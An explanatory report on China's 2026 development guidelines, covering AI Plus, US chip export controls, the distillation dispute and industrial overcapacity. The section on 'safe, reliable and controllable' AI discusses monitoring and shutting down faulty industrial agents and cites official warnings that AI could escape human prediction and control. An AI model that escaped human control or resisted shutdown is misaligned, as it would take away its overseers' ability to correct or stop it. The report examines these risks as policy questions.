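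The first result is fairly persuasive, because a mill can check it by weighing its billets. But CCTV gives no earlier error rate, so the improvement is unknown. The system saved a lot of steel if the workers were often 2% out before, but changed very little if they already got within 0.3%.

The reported savings are harder to interpret because CCTV attributes them to cheaper ironmaking and lower fuel use, which mostly occur before the billets are cut. Either the system does much more than cutting, or CCTV has credited it with savings from other improvements. The CCTV report also omits the cost of the system, the period over which the savings built up and the mill's total output. The case shows that AI can do a skilled and rather obscure job in a traditional industry, but not how much the mill's total factor productivity rose.

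It also shows why factory data is valuable and how AI affects the workers who supply it. Their advice went into a system that no longer depends on their judgement. CCTV doesn't report whether they got better jobs, kept the same ones or lost them.

### Does use in industry drive research?

The NDRC official's case for AI Plus includes advances in AI itself as well as savings in steel mills. According to Beijing News, the official argued that China's complete range of industries, huge market and many possible uses for AI would drive those advances, with innovation leading to new uses and those uses prompting more innovation. The industry ministry calls its own approach "application-led".

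The argument is strong for problems that only appear in use. A robot company learns more from 1,000 failed grips on a production line than from another year of perfect grips in the laboratory, and a country with more production lines can record such failures faster. Revenue from customers also pays for research. This is a good reason to expect China to do well in robots and industrial software.

The case for factory applications is weaker for the basic theory and core technology that measure 10 also calls for. An AI system for cutting steel billets can run on a fairly small model and ordinary chips. Its success doesn't help anyone design a better AI chip, and developers would mostly learn the same thing from 1,000 mills using similar software. If companies keep their data and failures private, even what they learn about steel won't spread far. The guidelines seem to reflect this, since measure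 10 lists theory, algorithms and computing as separate tasks, and measure 5 calls for using AI to speed up scientific research. Using AI to help scientists may well do more for research than any number of factory applications. Access to American chips and models also affects how far Chinese developers can get.

### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

The last sentence of measure 10 calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). If a chemical plant's AI agent started to recommend temperatures that were slightly too high, for example, monitoring would detect the change and a warning would go to other plants with the same agent. The emergency response would then be to limit what the agent can do, switch it off or return the plant to manual control. Each step depends on the one before, so a plant without monitoring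 will probably switch the agent off too late, even if its off switch works well.

The wording dates back to at least 2017, when the State Council's plan for AI referred to keeping its development safe, reliable and controllable. Xi used the phrase at a Politburo study session in 2018, and in April 2025 he said at another that China should build the same three systems to achieve this. The State Council's August 2025 AI Plus document put the phrase under international cooperation and the three systems under security, but the October 2026 guidelines put them back together.

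Xi began his 2025 sentence by calling for better laws, policies, rules on use and ethical standards, and the NDRC official repeated that part. Measure 10 leaves it out and starts with the monitoring. Measure 15 calls for stronger governance of AI and biotechnology, but only in one short sentence with no details.

The guidelines also call for coordinating "development and security", which means safety has to fit with growth. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, so it can cover a chemical leak, a stolen database or a political threat. The NDRC official said that technology could become a source of risk as well as a tool of development, and that officials should look ahead to problems of ethics, data and industry. In both Xinhua's version and the longer one, the official treated development and security as supporting each other and did not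 explain which should take priority when they conflict.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), makes innovation and development in AI the "first priority", while treating risk prevention as the starting point and purpose of governance. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, similarly listed "extreme loss-of-control risk" among five dangers, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). A single sentence in measure 10 has to cover both this risk and the much smaller one of a chemical plant overheating.

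### The rules behind the phrase

China already has binding rules on some AI. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies whose public services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. If such a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the problem. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to fix a violation or the case is serious.

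But the interim measures don't apply to companies that use the technology internally without offering it to the public, so they don't cover the steel mill's billet cutter or most of the industrial agents that AI Plus promotes. Ordinary workplace safety law still applies to the mill, and inspectors can stop dangerous production there. But inspectors who know furnaces well may know very little about why a model gave a particular instruction.

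TC260's framework covers more, including principles for grading risks, an appendix on managing AI agents and advice for those who build, run and use AI. But it is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. According to Xinhua, the industry ministry plans a database of security flaws in AI products and arrangements to monitor risks, share information about them and respond to them. Those plans match measure 10 most closely, since they would let one factory learn from another's failure.

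The police have begun to check how the existing rules work. On 6 December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's network security bureau published lessons from a year of inspecting AI models and services that had completed the filing process. Most operators had concentrated on preventing their models from producing unacceptable output. They could demonstrate little control over what happened to the models' output and data. Some had bought security equipment and never used it. The bureau stressed that filing is a condition of entry but does not prove safety, and that a company building a public service on someone else's registered model must complete its own registration and assessment.

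These findings suggest a problem with measure 15's shift from on-site inspections towards data. A company's data is only as reliable as the monitoring that produces it, and an unused machine can look adequate on a form.

### Control over the supply chain

"Controllable" also appears in another official phrase, 自主可控, or "independent and controllable". It means that China can make, maintain and improve a technology without depending on a foreign supplier or government. The phrase isn't in the October guidelines. In Geopolitechs' translation, the Party's 2025 proposals apply it to industrial chains. The NDRC official used it for the basic hardware and software that China's AI runs on.

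A factory can have either kind of control without the other. A foreign model running on imported chips may be safe and controllable if the factory monitors it carefully and can reliably shut it off, but it is not independent. A Chinese model on Chinese chips is independent, but it is not safe and controllable if nobody monitors it. English translations use "controllable" for both kinds, so a reader can easily mistake a sentence about chip supply for one about AI safety.

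The two can help each other. A company that holds its own copy of a model can test it, freeze it and go back to an older version, which it often can't do if the model runs on a foreign company's servers. They can also conflict, for example if a factory replaces proven foreign software with a domestic product that has more faults. Wang Lihong's five dangers include both "technological hegemony" and loss of control, so the regulator treats both as matters of AI security. A budget for AI security could then go mostly to replacing suppliers, with little left for monitoring what the systems do.

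### Who can stop a system?

The guidelines don't define "safe", "reliable" or "controllable", and they don't name the body responsible for monitoring. The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police and the NDRC all have some claim to that role. Measure 15 calls for joint supervision across departments, which helps them share information but can leave each waiting for another to act.

Under the guidelines, it isn't clear which regulator would handle a suspected fault in an AI agent that many chemical plants use, or whether a plant would have to report it. If 200 plants use the same agent and engineers at one of them suspect it caused a near miss, that plant can switch off its own copy. The developer could withdraw the agent everywhere, but it would lose money and perhaps admit liability, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. A regulator could consider the risk to all 200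 plants.

The guidelines also don't specify how much evidence is enough to justify a shutdown. If the authorities need proof that the agent caused the near miss, they may not get it before the second accident. If suspicion is enough, a rival or a nervous official could shut down 200 plants over a faulty sensor. The guidelines also don't cover who pays for an unnecessary shutdown or who decides that the agent can be restarted. The same questions apply when a model behaves dangerously in training, before any customer has it, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

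## How does rivalry with the United States shape the programme?

The October guidelines call for more computing power, better AI and breakthroughs in core technologies. American export rules affect how quickly China can achieve all three. The Chinese text, as Xinhua published it, never mentions the United States, sanctions or export controls. It doesn't mention chips or semiconductors either, though these fall under "new-generation information technology" in measure 7 and presumably under the unnamed core technologies of measures 2 and 10.

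### Rivalry in the text and the commentary

The guidelines come closest to addressing rivalry with the United States when they tell officials to manage the relationship between autonomy (自主, *zizhu*) and opening up (开放). *Zizhu*, which can also mean acting on one's own, is milder than 自立自强, the standard phrase for self-reliance, which the guidelines omit. *Zizhu* appears nowhere else in the document. The guidelines list the pair alongside government and market, so on paper officials should balance autonomy and openness rather than put either first.

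The NDRC official was blunter, ruling out begging for core technologies or buying them and telling Beijing News that China can fully guarantee its economic and defence security only by mastering them. The official mentioned "great-power rivalry" (大国博弈) in a different answer, as part of the background to the energy measures.

The official said that closed countries inevitably fall behind, and that China should use its political system, huge market, complete range of industries and skilled workforce to attract the best resources from abroad and so strengthen its own ability to innovate. In that account, openness is largely a way to achieve self-reliance.

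In its report on the guidelines, Reuters described China's support for high-tech industry as a drive for self-sufficiency "amid rivalry with the US". The agency added that context itself, but it was reasonable. The guidelines carry out the five-year plan, and the Party's October 2025 proposals for that plan, translated in CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), describe growing threats from "hegemonism" and an increasingly intense contest between great powers. The drafters had a diplomatic reason to leave the United States out, because the guidelines came about two weeks after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump, when both governments were trying to preserve a trade truce.

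### American export controls

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips. The rules also cover some goods made in other countries. If a Taiwanese factory uses American technology to make an AI chip, for example, it may need American permission to ship that chip to China.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
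| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of tool; 140 additions to a trade blacklist |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
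| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip |
| November 2026 | Controls on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The 2022 limits applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, kept the calculating speed, slowed the connections and sold the result in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 revision dropped the test of connection speed, so these chips needed licences too.

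A Chinese company doesn't have to import chips if it can rent them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that many American lawmakers saw this as a loophole. The US government filed its latest rule to close it on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's calculating speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip is rated at roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would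 reach the threshold. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same rating. The rule therefore allows enough computing for ordinary business use without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model.

Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is American-owned. It tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

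The controls on chipmaking tools depend on allies, because the most important supplier, ASML, is Dutch. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Dutch controls restrict some of the older ones. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by banning the servicing of machines that China's main chipmakers have already installed. It would also give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules.

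### China's countermeasures

China's most effective response has been to control mineral exports. The country refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some of these metals go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for seven of the rare earths. Licensing is more flexible than a ban, because officials can approve some customers and keep others waiting.

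In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. After trade talks it suspended the October measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the government extended the suspension by only two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) says the suspension also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The April 2025 licences are still in force.

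China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. It announced the extension on 24 November, five days after the American data-centre rule took effect, so it had not used these metals to retaliate. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the decision a sign of goodwill. But a two-month extension also lets China threaten to restore the ban every two months, and China has kept its separate ban on sales to American military users.

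China's mineral export controls, like US chip controls, risk pushing foreign customers to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

China's other response is to replace imports. Since the end of 2025, companies adding chipmaking capacity in China have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Chinese companies also need their own government's approval to import the Nvidia chips that American law allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

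### How dependent is China on foreign technology?

The effect of the rivalry varies a great deal between technologies. In AI chips, Chinese suppliers are catching up quickly in volume. Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, according to IDC research reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, which would replace at most about half of Nvidia's decline. Other Chinese companies, such as Alibaba's chip business and Cambricon, also sold more.

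These are counts of chips, which differ widely in power. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips have passed half of China's AI chip market as a whole, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. Running a finished model for customers is usually easier for domestic chips than training one, because a company can divide the work among many separate machines, whereas training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

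Memory is harder to assess because the public evidence is thinner and older. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. In 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and found older South Korean memory. In September 2025 Huawei said its chips due in 2026 would use its own high-bandwidth memory. That would remove a serious bottleneck if Huawei can make enough, which the announcement doesn't establish.

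China is furthest behind in lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chip plants bought 35% of their equipment from Chinese suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The suppliers' share was over 40% in etching and in depositing thin films, but only 18% in lithography, mostly for less advanced work.

China has made progress with "immersion" machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water to print finer patterns. In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter said that a state-owned Shanghai company had begun producing them, according to Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML delivers around 130 a year. The Chinese machines still need testing in factories, and many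 of their critical parts come from Japan, so a chipmaker that used them to replace Dutch machines would still depend on foreign parts.

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. China has a prototype that generates the light but, as of August, had not printed a chip. The government aims to make chips with the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a Shanghai start-up presented a separate 15-watt light source in October. ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts. More light means shorter exposures, so a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a commercial factory.

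Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One thought China might be announcing progress to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Another pointed to pressure on state-funded researchers to show results. These are good reasons to doubt any timeline, including the specialists' own, until China produces working chips with such a machine.

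The gap is much smaller in AI models, which is surprising given how far behind China is in chipmaking equipment. The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has won users in the United States. Chinese developers have used their chips efficiently, stockpiled foreign ones and rented others abroad. The American government says they have also copied American models.

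### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. For a difficult programming problem, the strong model's worked solution can replace one the developer would otherwise pay an expert to write. The developer never sees the strong model's inner workings, and it still needs its own chips, engineers and base model.

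On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said the companies sent requests through several routes to get around access restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

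Two Chinese ministries replied the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

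The commerce ministry has a point, since developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is about permission, because the companies' terms restrict using their models to build competitors. But the two Chinese replies are hard to reconcile, because if learning from American models is normal practice, some of China's progress probably came from them rather than from self-reliance alone.

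It is unclear how much distillation improved the Chinese models, because the scale of the copying doesn't show its effect. But distillation does make Chinese companies dependent on American models in a way that chip statistics don't capture. A company that lost access to those models would keep the improvements it had already made, but it couldn't distil the next American model.

### The 2026 summits

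Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a larger part of the agenda. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, on the day the American data-centre rule took effect.

The tone between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was very friendly. According to the Chinese account, reported in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export controls and saw Trump as its best chance of doing so. But the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness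 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remark in an interview does not commit either government to much.

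The truce faces its next deadline on 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal to test it. A chip plant takes years to build and runs for decades, so its managers can hardly choose suppliers based on a two-month extension, and even a successful summit does little to weaken the case for Chinese equipment.

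### Measure 17 and foreign partners

Measure 17 is the guidelines' main statement on openness. It encourages foreign venture capital firms and international standards bodies to come to China, and calls on free-trade zones to attract advanced technology, money and skills from abroad. It also calls for shared science parks, joint laboratories with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), and a leading role in large international science projects. Finally, it promises an "efficient, convenient and secure" system for moving data across borders.

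Each invitation has limits, and the United States imposes some of them. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or certain kinds of AI. A Shanghai chip start-up may welcome a Californian fund that the US government won't allow to invest. Investors from Europe, the Gulf or South-East Asia could replace some of the American money, though perhaps not the expertise and contacts of an experienced Silicon Valley investor.

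Joint research with the United States has narrowed too. The two governments renewed their science agreement for five years in December 2024 but limited it to basic research. Belt and Road laboratories are easier to set up because few partner governments share American fears about China. These laboratories can spread Chinese technology and standards, and some will do valuable science. But China will be the more advanced partner in many fields, and it is unlikely to learn how to build an EUV lithography machine from this work.

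China itself imposes most of the limits on data. Suppose a German carmaker wants its engineers in Stuttgart to improve its driver-assistance software using video it recorded on Chinese roads. Since March 2024, most companies have been able to send ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without a special procedure. But "important data", which may include detailed road footage, still needs a security assessment. If approval is slow or uncertain, the carmaker will hire a second team in China. That brings jobs and skills to China, but not the free flow of data that measure 17 seems to promise. The measure contains no new thresholds or deadlines, so its value to the carmaker depends on later rules.

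### Are openness and self-reliance compatible?

Self-reliance is compatible with buying from abroad if it only means being able to make something in an emergency. China could buy the best foreign machine tools in normal times and keep a domestic alternative ready. Foreign suppliers would lose little, and Chinese factories would keep using the better product.

As with the machine-tool controller, a domestic alternative improves only if customers use it. The government therefore has to reserve some of the market for Chinese suppliers, and the rule on chipmaking equipment reserves half of new purchases.

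A foreign company may do well in China for ten years, train local engineers and suppliers, and then lose its customers to a competitor that learned from it, roughly as happened with high-speed trains. Some companies will accept this risk because the market is so large, but others will keep their best technology at home. The NDRC official's argument that China should use openness to build its own strength may reassure Chinese readers more than foreign investors.

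The two aims conflict much less in technologies that governments don't treat as strategic. A foreign maker of textile machinery, a cancer researcher or a designer of wind farms can gain from China without entering a security dispute. Since most of the guidelines concern ordinary industries, the aims can coexist across much of the programme. In chips, however, the Chinese government has already shown which aim it prefers by restricting imports that the United States was willing to allow.

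### Have the controls slowed China or hastened substitution?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that the controls had backfired. He said that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". He had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but the figures on equipment support part of his case. The domestic share rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, which is very fast for an industry in which customers are very reluctant to change suppliers.

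US export controls cut off China's access to some foreign machines and made the long-term supply of the rest unreliable. This gave Chinese toolmakers the first customers they had struggled to find even with subsidies.

The best evidence that the controls have slowed China comes from Chinese companies' behaviour. Chinese developers rent American chips in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good for training AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Lithography provides further evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that every advanced chip China makes still comes from ASML machines. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for defects.

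Nvidia's falling share is weaker evidence for either side than it looks, because American rules limited what Nvidia could sell and the Chinese government limited what Chinese companies could buy. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government had already begun to steer buyers towards domestic chips. The figures therefore don't show how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them choose.

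The controls have probably held back China's most advanced work, especially large-scale training and the manufacture of the best chips, while also giving its less advanced suppliers customers and money. Disagreement about whether the controls are wise is therefore largely about timing. People who think the next few years of AI will be decisive may accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for a delay now, while those who expect a long commercial competition will not think the delay is worth that. Neither side can measure the delay directly, since nobody can observe a China that had free access to American chips.

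### Would the programme exist without the rivalry?

Much of the programme would probably exist without the rivalry. The Party's October 2025 proposals list great-power rivalry among China's difficulties, but they also list weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, an ageing and changing population, and the slow replacement of old sources of growth. Housing and related industries, which by common estimates once made up around a quarter of the economy, have been in a slump since 2021. The government can no longer rely on building flats or on a growing workforce, so it needs higher productivity.

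The history supports this view. Made in China 2025 came out three years before the trade dispute began. In 2006, 16 years before the first broad chip controls, the State Council published a science plan that aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to 30% or less by 2020. But China already feared being cut off by then, because Western governments had restricted its access to military and other sensitive technology for decades.

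The guidelines' plans for better seeds, carbon trading, vocational training and fewer regulatory inspections would all make sense even without export controls. Rivalry matters most in measure 2, on core technologies, and in the parts of AI Plus that depend on domestic chips and software, where it changes how much the government is willing to pay. A government interested only in growth would let a chip plant buy the most productive machines available instead of requiring half of its equipment to be Chinese.

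China would probably keep that requirement even if the United States lifted its controls. Within a few years, Chinese officials have watched the United States ban a chip, allow it and then restrict access to similar ones abroad. A later president could restore any controls that Trump removed, and by then a Chinese toolmaker that had lost its customers might no longer be in business to replace the imports.

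## Why do the guidelines warn against bubbles and blind investment?

Most of the October guidelines tell officials what to build or reform. The closing part tells them what to avoid. In the text that Xinhua published, the main warnings are:

| Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 不能脱实向虚 | Don't shift from the real economy to speculation |
| 不能贪大求全 | Don't chase size or try to have every industry |
| 不能搞泡沫化 | Don't create bubbles |
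| 不能出现产业空心化或产业断层 | Don't let industry hollow out or its chain break |
| 不能盲目求新、顾此失彼 | Don't blindly pursue the new and neglect the rest |
| 严禁借发展新质生产力之名违规滥用政策 | Abuse of policy in the name of new quality productive forces is strictly forbidden |
| 造成重大损失的严肃追究责任 | Officials answer for major losses from stampedes, blind investment and the like |

The threat in the last clause applies only after a major loss, so it does not apply to a mayor who invests blindly but happens to avoid one.

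These warnings respond to the mistakes that the NDRC official listed in Beijing News: neglect of traditional industries, development without reform, and near-identical local plans for new industries. A mayor can show a visiting leader a robot factory, which is more impressive than a modernised dye works and more visible than a better bankruptcy procedure.

The plans are very similar. A Yicai research institute counted the industries that cities named in their plans for 2026 to 2030, according to 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a column on a Chinese business website. It found the low-altitude economy in 257 plans, high-end equipment in 217, new materials in 212 and artificial intelligence in 119. China has 293 prefecture-level cities. Cities can name an industry without investing in it, so the count overstates how much they will build, but it shows that many of them want the same industries.

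### Why local officials copy each other

Higher-level Party leaders decide which local officials to promote, and they can see growth and big projects more easily than good judgement. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that faster growth made provincial leaders more likely to be promoted and less likely to be removed between 1979 and 1995. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They found that connections mattered for rank in the Central Committee, but found no evidence that growth was rewarded. Still, an official who needs a patron's favour also has a reason to build whatever the leadership has just praised.

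Frequent turnover makes the problem worse, because a city's leaders often move on after three or four years and can open a factory in that time but not find out whether it is profitable.

Local governments also want factories for the tax revenue. They keep half of the value-added tax, and most of that share goes to the place where the goods are made, wherever the customers live. A city can therefore collect more from a car plant than from residents who buy cars made elsewhere.

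Cities have long attracted factories by selling them land cheaply, making up for it by selling residential land at high prices. That worked until the housing slump, when local governments' revenue from land sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to less than 5 trillion in 2024. They now have less to offer investors and a greater need for other revenue.

Many local governments have turned to government investment funds, which buy shares in companies. The city of Hefei made the method famous in 2020, when its investors agreed to put 7 billion yuan into Nio, a struggling maker of electric cars. Nio moved its China headquarters there, and the city later sold some of its stake at a profit. By the end of 2024, the research firm Zero2IPO had counted more than 2,000 government funds, with a combined target size of nearly 13 trillion yuan.

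These funds often came with a local investment quota. A city that contributed 1 billion yuan might require the fund's manager to bring 1.5 billion yuan of investment to the city. The manager then had to find a company willing to build there, even if its factory would be better placed elsewhere. A company that raised money from five cities might end up with five factories.

### Ten provinces and one product

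Suppose China can sell 100 million solar panels a year, at home and abroad, and ten provinces each build a plant that can make 20 million a year. Together the plants can make 200 million, so on average they run at half capacity.

Each plant spends 2 billion yuan a year on loans, buildings and machines, plus 300 yuan on materials and labour for every panel. At full capacity it makes 20 million panels a year, and each costs 400 yuan. At half capacity it makes 10 million, and each costs 500 yuan, because the same 2 billion is spread over half as many panels.

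The price will probably fall below both figures. A plant with idle machines gains a little from any order priced above 300 yuan, since it owes the loan payments either way. Its competitors reason the same way and keep cutting prices. At 400 yuan, where a full plant would break even, each half-empty plant loses 1 billion yuan a year.

Yet each province still got construction work, several thousand jobs and some tax. If one province had stayed out, it would have had no plant, and the plants in the other nine would be running at 56% of capacity instead of 50%. No province can fix the overcapacity by holding back on its own. The losses fall largely on shareholders, banks and the plants' competitors, many of them in other provinces.

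The Chinese word for this kind of competition is "involution" (内卷). Local governments or their banks keep alive the weakest companies, which competition would usually drive out, so the price war continues. Customers benefit from the low prices, but China has paid for plants it didn't need, and the machines in them are the clearest waste.

### Solar panels and electric cars

Solar manufacturing now looks like an example of overinvestment. Yicai's *刘汉元：多晶硅行业最有条件“反内卷”成功* (2026) reports that Liu Hanyuan put the industry's overall capacity utilisation at about 50%. Liu chairs Tongwei, a leading producer of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. He blamed a shrinking market as well as growing capacity. China connected 110 gigawatts of new solar power to the grid in the first nine months of 2026, 53.9% less than in the same period of 2025. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because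 developers had rushed to finish projects before new electricity-pricing rules took effect in June 2025.

By September polysilicon was selling for less than its average production cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Daqo, a polysilicon producer, spent 39.76 yuan to make each kilogram in the third quarter and sold it for 27.75 yuan, according to 中财网's *大全能源反内卷见效 价格回暖叠加AIDC第二曲线* (2026), an investor news item. Prices for one grade had steadied at 43 yuan by early November, but that figure appears to include 13% value-added tax. Without the tax it would be about 38 yuan, still slightly less than Daqo's third-quarter cost.

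Carmakers are in less trouble, but their profits are falling. The industry's profit margin was 4.3% in 2024, 4.1% in 2025 and 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry* (2026). In September it was 1.4%, the lowest monthly figure on record. Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, called price wars the root cause. He also cited cautious buyers and more expensive metals and chips, which would have made the year hard for carmakers even without excess capacity.

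Gao and Huo (2026), in *汽车大战*, describe a car industry in which the leading companies keep expanding while weaker ones use little of their capacity. Local governments played down capacity limits to attract investment, and now protect failing companies from closure or takeover. So an efficient carmaker that needs another plant may build one even when a plant in the next province is half empty.

### Robots with official customers

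Humanoid robots may be at an earlier stage of the same process. In November 2025 the NDRC counted more than 150 Chinese companies making them and warned about near-identical products. In August 2026 its spokesperson, Li Chao, again told the robot industry to avoid blind imitation and a herd mentality, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026). Revenue across the whole robot sector rose 24.5% in the first half of the year, but that total includes ordinary factory arms, which have had paying customers for decades.

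Demand for humanoid robots is harder to judge. AsiaOne's *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), a Reuters story, describes centres where robots collect training data, and joint ventures in which local governments may provide 80% to 90% of the initial investment. These projects buy robots, which gives the makers revenue to show investors. A person close to those investors estimated that some companies would lose 60% to 70% of their value without revenue from such data centres.

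A city can thus help create the demand that seems to justify its investment. The data may still be useful for training robots, but orders from a publicly funded training centre are poor evidence that a warehouse operator would buy the same robot.

### Are the AI data centres empty?

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Small places are building too. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that a 100-billion-yuan computing park is planned on a barren island in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan data centre. Jiashan lies within one of the ten national data-centre clusters, but Guangdong's cluster is in Shaoguan, well to the north of Shatian.

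Estimates of how much of this capacity is in use differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Racks with equipment in them, all data centres, June 2026 | 71.4% |
| AI chip-hours used, as a share of those available, 2025 | 36.8% |
| Average use of AI computing centres, industry estimates | about 30% |
| Use of chips at leading computing platforms | 90–95% |

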